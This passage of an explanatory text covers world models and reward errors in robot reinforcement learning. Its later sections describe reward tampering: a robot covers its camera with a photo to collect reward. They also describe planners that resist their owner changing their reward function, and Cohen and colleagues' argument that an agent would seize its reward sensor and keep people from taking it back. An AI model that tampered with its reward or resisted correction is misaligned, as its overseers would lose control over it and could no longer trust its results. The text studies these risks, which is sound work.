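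MOReL, from the same year, uses a harsher penalty. When the models disagree too much about a transition in an imagined rollout, the rollout moves to a state with a very low reward and stays there. This gives strong guarantees about how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. HaWMPO (2026) applies a similar idea to video models for robots, penalising the parts of a rollout where the generated video departs badly from reality.

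Pessimism can make an agent miss good options. Neither Anna nor Ben ever combined the handle grip with the approach from the front, so a strong penalty might rule out the best way to shelve the cup. The models in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake. If they all learned from recordings in which no push spilled the tea, they may all predict that pushing is safe, and the penalty will be close to zero. Training several copies of a video model with a billion parameters takes a lot of compute, too.

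Fresh real data can correct errors that the whole ensemble shares. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used policies' exploitation of flaws to decide which data to collect. They trained policies inside a video model of a humanoid robot, whose task was to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. When a policy exploited a flaw in the world model or the reward model to earn an artificially high return, they ran that policy on the real robot and trained the model further on recordings of the run. They did this seven times. People also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to look for places where it predicted poorly.

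The seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings to the 16.5 hours the team already had. Collecting them takes little time with a robot lifting a light box, but it means running policies that the engineers expect to fail. For a car or a surgical robot, they would need another way to get the data. Each round also corrects only the errors that the latest policy exposed, and the next policy may expose others. *RENEW* proposes using preferences to help repair the model's transitions, which could replace some of these physical trials.

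Designers can also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does, but this excludes better behaviour that nobody recorded. The restriction gives some protection against a wrong reward too, because a reward function is more likely to fit behaviour that its designer had in mind. Amigo and colleagues trained their policies from scratch without such a restriction, which may partly explain why they needed so many rounds of correction.

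### Why a better model doesn't repair the reward

Improving the transition model does not correct errors in the reward. In the bound by Timor and colleagues, perfect transitions remove the ε_dyn term but leave the ε_rew term unchanged. If the reward is wrong, a more accurate model can even lower the return that the owner cares about.

An error in the model can hide an error in the reward. Suppose the owner who minds spills has a robot with the hurried owner's reward function, which gives 10 for a shelved cup, nothing for a spill and −5 per step. Suppose also that the robot's model underestimates the chance that pushing will get the cup to the shelf, putting it at only 0.2. The predicted return for pushing is then 0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3. Grasping has a predicted return of −2, so the robot grasps, which is worth 5 to the owner. When an engineer corrects the model, the predicted return for pushing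 rises to 0, so the robot pushes, which is worth −2 to the owner.

When a robot does something unwelcome, engineers can compare the outcome with the model's forecast to tell whether the model or the reward is at fault. If the model predicted that the cup would reach the shelf but the cup spilled, the model may be at fault, although a single spill could be bad luck. If the model gave a spill the right probability and the robot pushed the cup anyway, the reward is at fault. Another possibility is goal misgeneralisation, where an actor has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

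Correcting a wrong reward requires information about what people want. An agent can treat the written reward as evidence of this, as in inverse reward design, or people can give feedback on the agent's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes the second approach and proves that, under certain conditions, the repaired reward doesn't reverse the order of its own best policy and a reference policy. Optimising the repaired reward then doesn't lead to a policy worse than the reference. This guarantee is possible because it covers only those two policies, and a third might still be much better than both.

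Skalse and colleagues argue that one can't safely optimise a learned reward without limit, and that engineers should use it to train a policy under controlled conditions, then validate the policy before deploying it. They admit that their strict definition weakens this conclusion. The advice is still sensible for world models, because engineers can't tell from a high score in simulation whether the transitions, the reward or both are wrong.

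### Tampering with the reward

A reward must reach the agent through some physical process, such as a camera, a program and a computer's memory. Reward tampering means interfering with that process. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. Others distinguish it from "gaming", in which the agent exploits a badly written rule without interfering with the process. Skalse and colleagues consider that distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state description included its effects.

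Whether a planner has a reason to tamper depends on what it maximises. Suppose a camera above the shelf sends the cup robot 10 points when it detects a cup, and each step costs 1. The robot could tape a photograph of a cup over the lens, which takes three steps and fools the camera 95% of the time. A planner might maximise the reward signal that it expects to receive:

predicted signal: 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5

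That beats grasping the cup, which is worth 5, so this planner reaches for the tape. Another planner might use the same world model but apply its present reward function to the predicted position of the cup:

present reward function: 0 − 3 = −3

If the planner uses the tape, the predicted state still has no cup on the shelf, so that plan earns no reward and the planner grasps the cup instead. Both planners predict the tape's effect on the camera equally well.

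In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues analysed planners that score future states with their present reward function. This removes the incentive to rewrite the function. If the robot could change its spill penalty from −20 to +20, it would still count the resulting spills at −20 when planning. However, it might also object to its owner changing the function, since the robot would then do things that score badly by the present one. Everitt and colleagues also describe a variant that ignores this effect when it plans and so has no reason to resist, but it may make plans that it later abandons.

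Whether a robot can earn reward without doing the task also depends on what the reward function takes as input. If the function scores predicted camera images, a photograph of a cup placed over the lens scores as well as a real cup. World-Gymnast's judge, for example, receives only generated frames. A function that scores the cup's position avoids this problem, but the model must then estimate that position correctly from images the robot may have tampered with.

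When a reward model learns from recorded signals, as DreamerV3's does, it is unclear whether it ties reward to the state of the world or to the sensor's report of it. If the recordings contain no tampering, "a cup is on the shelf" and "the camera detects a cup" predict the rewards equally well. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would think of both explanations and could test them with a simple experiment, such as covering the camera. If the reward turned out to depend on what the camera detected, the agent would do best by taking control of the camera and keeping people from taking it back. They conclude that the result could be catastrophic.

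The argument assumes that the agent plans to maximise reward, that nothing in its design strongly favours the explanation its owner intended, and that it could prevail against people who tried to stop it. Everitt and colleagues' designs address the second assumption, if engineers can define the relevant state well enough. Turner challenges the first in an essay on reward. If an actor has earned rewards only by shelving cups, its training has not reinforced covering cameras, and it may never try to. This reply is weaker for a planner that searches for the highest predicted signal, because such a planner needs no practice at tampering if its world model can predict what the tape would do.
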